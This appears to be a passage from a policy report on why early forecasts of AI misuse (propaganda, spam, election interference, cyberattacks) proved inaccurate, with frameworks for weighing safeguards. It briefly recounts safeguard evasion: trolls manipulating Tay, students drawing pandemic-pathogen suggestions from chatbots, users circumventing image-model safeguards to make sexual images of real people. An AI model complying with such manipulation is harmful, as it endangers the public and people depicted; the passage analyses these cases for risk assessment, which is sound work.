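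Another event in 2016 was a better guide to how some people would use GPT-3. That March, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and internet trolls fed it offensive phrases until it repeated them. Solaiman and colleagues cited Tay in 2019 as the standard example of what unskilled users can do to an AI system. So OpenAI's staff knew that some people enjoy making a chatbot say offensive things, but they gave racist role-play much less weight than propaganda in their early risk assessments.

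Forecasters reasonably started from past cases, but they relied too heavily on influence operations, even though email spam and online fraud were at least as well documented. The memory of 2016 helps to explain why propaganda received so much attention, but not why predictions about its effects were wrong. It also explains little about the forecasts of cyberattacks, where the main error was in the timing.

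### Testing what models could write

Early studies mostly tested whether a model could produce harmful text, but it was more important to know whether a shortage of text was limiting malicious actors. Researchers measured how credible GPT-2's news stories were and how well it imitated extremist manifestos, but not how much time or money it would save a propagandist. Solaiman and colleagues recognised this gap and wrote that comparisons of models should consider the time and expertise needed to produce a text with and without a model. Brundage and colleagues had also acknowledged that propaganda doesn't need AI to be effective.

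*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) gives a similar example from biology. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and to explain how to make them. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and journalists, but it did not test whether the students could have found the same information with a search engine. Later studies that made this comparison gave a less clear picture of the threat.

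The 2024 elections fit this explanation well. According to the bottleneck argument, propagandists were short of attention and trust rather than text, and most of the operations that investigators exposed did struggle to find an audience. The argument plausibly also applies to the limit on GPT-3's output. OpenAI assumed that propagandists needed help with long texts, which take longer to write, but it has not published a test of that assumption.

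Cyberattacks are a harder case, because a comparison with existing tools can also make a threat look too small. When OpenAI asked whether its models gave attackers new capabilities, it left out the skilled labour that later models supplied. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) defines added risk better, by including existing threats that AI amplifies as well as new ones. It divides a cyberattack into seven steps and considers what AI adds to each.

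*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations do not systematically compare open-weight models with the tools people already have.

### Taking a list for a ranking

Safety researchers often list the worst harms they can think of, and readers may assume that these are also the most likely. For example, readers probably took the World Economic Forum's severity ranking in January 2024 as a prediction about that year's elections.

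OpenAI's list of malicious uses for GPT-2 could also be misread this way, since it gave no probabilities. But OpenAI encouraged the emphasis on propaganda by discussing disinformation, and not spam, later in its announcement.

A misreading does not explain the missed forecast for GPT-3, because OpenAI itself misjudged how common some kinds of misuse would be. It also does not explain why cyberattacks came later than predicted.

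### Who took part

Perhaps the forecasters consulted too many experts on security and disinformation and too few on fraud, advertising and search. The published lists of participants partly support this.

Brundage and colleagues name 36 people who attended their workshop. Eleven belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, both of which studied threats to humanity's future. Seven, including one of those eleven, worked for OpenAI, DeepMind, Google or Microsoft. The rest included specialists in law, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. Nobody represented a bank or a consumer protection agency, and the participant from Google, Tim Hwang, worked on AI policy rather than search.

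However, a participant's affiliation does not always show their relevant expertise. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had studied bank fraud for decades. Ben Laurie of DeepMind had co-written a paper, cited in the report, that criticised a proposal to deter spam by requiring the sender's computer to do some work for each email. The workshop's scope may therefore have mattered more than its guest list, because even an expert on content farms would have had little reason to mention recipe sites at an event called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence".

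Goldstein and colleagues name 23 of the 30 experts at their 2021 workshop, without affiliations, and describe the group's fields as AI, influence operations and policy analysis. At least one participant, Yoel Roth, worked on site integrity at Twitter, where spam was common. The workshop was about propaganda, so its focus on that subject was reasonable, but OpenAI's 2022 retrospective mentions no similar workshop on spam or fraud. Goldstein and colleagues also acknowledge that their backgrounds might have biased them, since several worked for AI developers.

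The explanation fits GPT-2 best. OpenAI consulted security experts, defence and intelligence policymakers, companies that disinformation campaigns might target, and activists who worked on disinformation and online abuse. Its four research partners studied disinformation, extremism, bias and the detection of machine-written text, but not fraud or advertising.

On elections, the World Economic Forum's broad panel ranked misinformation as the top risk, while some specialists, such as Simon and Altay, were sceptical. A panel with more specialists might have been less alarmed. Cybersecurity experts helped write the 2018 report, which was broadly right about automated hacking but wrong about how soon it would arrive. OpenAI has not said whom it consulted about the limit on GPT-3's output.

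Experts can also misjudge an adversary they have studied for years. Goldstein and Sastry warn of "mirroring", in which analysts assume that an adversary will use a system the way they would. They also describe US government analysts in the 1980s who feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Publication did not help the Soviets do this, but criminals used encryption to hide their activities. Clark attributes a similar error to OpenAI, whose staff had imagined an opponent as skilled as themselves.

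### Whether the warnings worked

A forecast can also fail because people acted on it. For example, Google thought its warning to a software maker might have prevented criminals from attacking many organisations at once. If warnings and safeguards have also kept the harm from propaganda modest so far, that is a success for the forecasters.

Spam filters are an example of prevention that can be measured well. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) cites an estimate that people would encounter 300 times as much spam email if companies had not invested in blocking it. Researchers can make such an estimate because filters can record the messages they block, but there is no way to count the propagandists who read about a model's safeguards and decided not to try.

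The best available test of whether safeguards limited propaganda is to compare similar models with and without them. If safeguards were the main constraint on propagandists, the LLaMA leak should have led to a surge in propaganda, but no one has documented one. The Russian network CopyCop also gained little from using models without safeguards. This is some evidence that safeguards on commercial models were not the main reason AI had little effect on the 2024 elections.

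Image generators suggest that safeguards can matter. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* reports that people used open models to create vast numbers of fake sexual images of real people. Users could easily get around the safeguards and fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, whereas the developer of a closed model can block such requests. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but that took skill. Open models removed that obstacle, and the images could do harm without persuading a large audience. Text propaganda differs in both respects, which may be why removing the safeguards made less difference there.

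Better comparisons are hard to make because nobody monitors most uses of open-weight models, and the people who choose them may differ from those who use ChatGPT. The models also differ in quality and convenience, so a gap in misuse might have little to do with safeguards. Social networks and email filters work against misuse of both kinds of model, which could hide an effect of the safeguards. An experiment would be more convincing, but as Goldstein and Sastry point out, researchers cannot ethically give a new model to Russia's Internet Research Agency to see how the agency uses it. Developers could publish how many harmful requests they refuse and how often the same users try again, but they couldn't see who moved to another model.

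Prevention probably doesn't explain why GPT-2 was misused less than predicted, since other groups soon replicated the model. GPT-3's length limit apparently prevented little, but OpenAI also screened customers and restricted how quickly they could send requests, partly to curb spam. These measures may have prevented some misuse. Developers have also interrupted individual cyberattacks, but this doesn't explain why there were so few serious AI-run attacks before 2025. A more likely reason is that earlier models were less capable.

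### Forecasts without dates

Clark compares forecasters of misuse to investors who correctly predict that a price will fall but run out of money before it does. Clark thinks forecasters who understand a technology can often foresee what people will do with it, but have a poor record of predicting when they will do it, on what scale and with how much harm.

Both GPT-2 and cyberattacks fit this description. Brundage and colleagues considered technologies over a five-year horizon, but they set no deadline for attacks. Someone who treated the five years as a deadline would have concluded in February 2023 that the forecast was exaggerated, since serious attacks run largely by AI were still more than two years away.

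OpenAI may have been right to worry about long texts, but too early. Iranian operators later used ChatGPT to polish articles attributed to invented journalists, which is much like the misuse OpenAI had tried to prevent by limiting GPT-3's output.

Forecasts that AI would disrupt the 2024 elections are hard to defend as correct but early, because those elections had fixed dates. A prediction that AI will disrupt a later election is a new forecast.

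Dates would have made the other forecasts easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers. In most of the papers, fewer than half of the forecasts came true.

### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | GPT-2 | GPT-3 output limit | 2024 elections | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters copied the Russian campaign of 2016 | Plausible | Partly: OpenAI copied past campaigns, but probably not this one | Plausible | Poor fit |
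| Tests measured what models could write, not what actors lacked | Good fit | Plausible | Good fit | Partly: many attackers did lack skilled labour |
| Readers took a list of grave harms for a ranking by likelihood | Partly | Poor fit | Plausible | Poor fit |
| Forecasters consulted too few experts on fraud, advertising and search | Plausible | Unknown | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| Warnings and safeguards prevented the harm | Poor fit | Unclear | Perhaps slightly | Only in individual cases |
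| Forecasts gave no date | Good fit | Partly | Poor fit | Good fit |

These verdicts are judgements, and the explanations can overlap. The best supported explanations are that researchers tested the wrong thing, which led people to overestimate the effects of propaganda, and that forecasters gave no dates, which made accurate warnings about hacking look false for years.

### Guarding against a rare disaster

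A forecaster could accept all of these criticisms and still say the warnings were justified. Buying fire insurance isn't a mistake just because the house never burns down. Similarly, a developer can be right to prepare for a biological attack that will probably never happen, because a single attack could kill so many people. Anderljung and Hazell argue that sufficiently severe misuse deserves considerable effort to prevent, even if a technology does more good than harm overall.

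Developers have a limited number of investigators, so investigating one danger leaves less time for others. A company with only one team, for example, may have to choose between two dangers. The expected loss from each is the danger's probability multiplied by the damage it would do.

| Invented annual figures | Rare grave harm | Common small harm |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 chance in 1,000 | 1 million cases |
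| Loss each time | $10 billion | $50 |
| Expected loss | $10 million | $50 million |
| Share the team could prevent | 50% | 5% |
| Expected saving | $5 million | $2.5 million |

The common harm costs five times as much on average, but the team should still work on the rare one, because the team can prevent a larger share of that harm. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the expected saving from working on the rare harm would fall to $500,000, and the team should choose the common one. The right choice therefore depends on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. Society also has reason to give a disaster it could not recover from more weight than its average loss implies.

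This defence works well for biological weapons but less well for OpenAI's early focus on propaganda, because a company can prepare for a possible disaster without overlooking a harm that is already happening, such as medical spam. The defence also justifies taking precautions but not telling people that the harm is likely or imminent.

One way to reduce the conflict is to invest in measures that would be useful whichever danger proves most important. Clark now favours such measures over policies designed for one predicted future. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI recommended one such measure, more systematic government monitoring of the social effects of AI.

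### What a better threat model would ask

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which an actor obtains the necessary capabilities and uses them, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. A model supplies only some of the capabilities. In one case they discuss, two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program so that it favoured toxic molecules. Within a few hours, the program had produced more than 40,000 on an ordinary laptop, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. To hurt anyone, an attacker would still have to make the substance and spread it. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think that controls on chemical suppliers and laboratories probably matter more than restrictions on the software.

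One proposed test of whether a restriction is worthwhile multiplies two ratios. The "Value Ratio" is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The "Targetedness Ratio" is the share of that harm the restriction prevents divided by the share of that benefit it removes. If the product is above 1, the harm prevented is greater than the benefit lost, leaving aside the cost of running the restriction.

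The limit on the length of GPT-3's output is an example. Suppose customers would generate one propaganda article for every 100 honest ones, and each propaganda article does 20 times as much harm as an honest one does good. The Value Ratio is then 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2. The limit blocks long texts whatever their purpose, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and the product of the two ratios is 0.2. The limit would therefore prevent five times as much good as harm. It would break even only if each propaganda article did 100 times as much harm as an honest one did good.

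A more selective measure could do better. An early OpenAI detector flagged 26% of machine-written text and 9% of human-written text. If software blocked propaganda and honest articles at those rates, respectively, the Targetedness Ratio would be about 2.9 and the product about 0.6, which is still too low. The rates are only an illustration, since the detector was built to identify machine-written text rather than propaganda. A forecast that propagandists might use a model contains none of the numbers a developer needs for this calculation.

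Goldstein and Sastry, who had also worked on the 2023 propaganda forecast, suggest collecting the missing evidence in three stages, which give the PPOu framework its name:

1. Plausibility: can the model do the harmful task at all, even once?
2. Performance: how well, cheaply and reliably can it do the task, compared with the tools an actor already has?
3. Observed use: who is using it for this purpose, in what way and how often?

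In 2019 OpenAI had good evidence that GPT-2 could write plausible fake news, some evidence about how well it did so, and almost none about real use. OpenAI might have made a better forecast about spam by asking how reliably the model could write it. GPT-2 was too unreliable to help spammers much, but a forecaster could have predicted that spammers would adopt language models once most messages were usable without editing and anyone could generate them in bulk. That forecast would not have needed a date, and OpenAI could have checked it against GPT-3.

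Information about real use can also correct a mistaken idea of the threat. Goldstein and Sastry describe a hypothetical case in which researchers worry that terrorists will ask a model to design a chemical weapon, but the terrorists use it to plan the timing and location of an attack. Safeguards that block only questions about chemistry would not block those requests.

The framework's main weakness is that it applies only to misuses somebody has already thought of. Random samples of real conversations can reveal others, and Williams and colleagues used such samples to predict rates of misbehaviour, generally to within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But a company needs users before it can collect these samples. OpenAI had none when it first opened GPT-3 to outside developers, so it had to rely on imagination and on earlier cases such as Tay.
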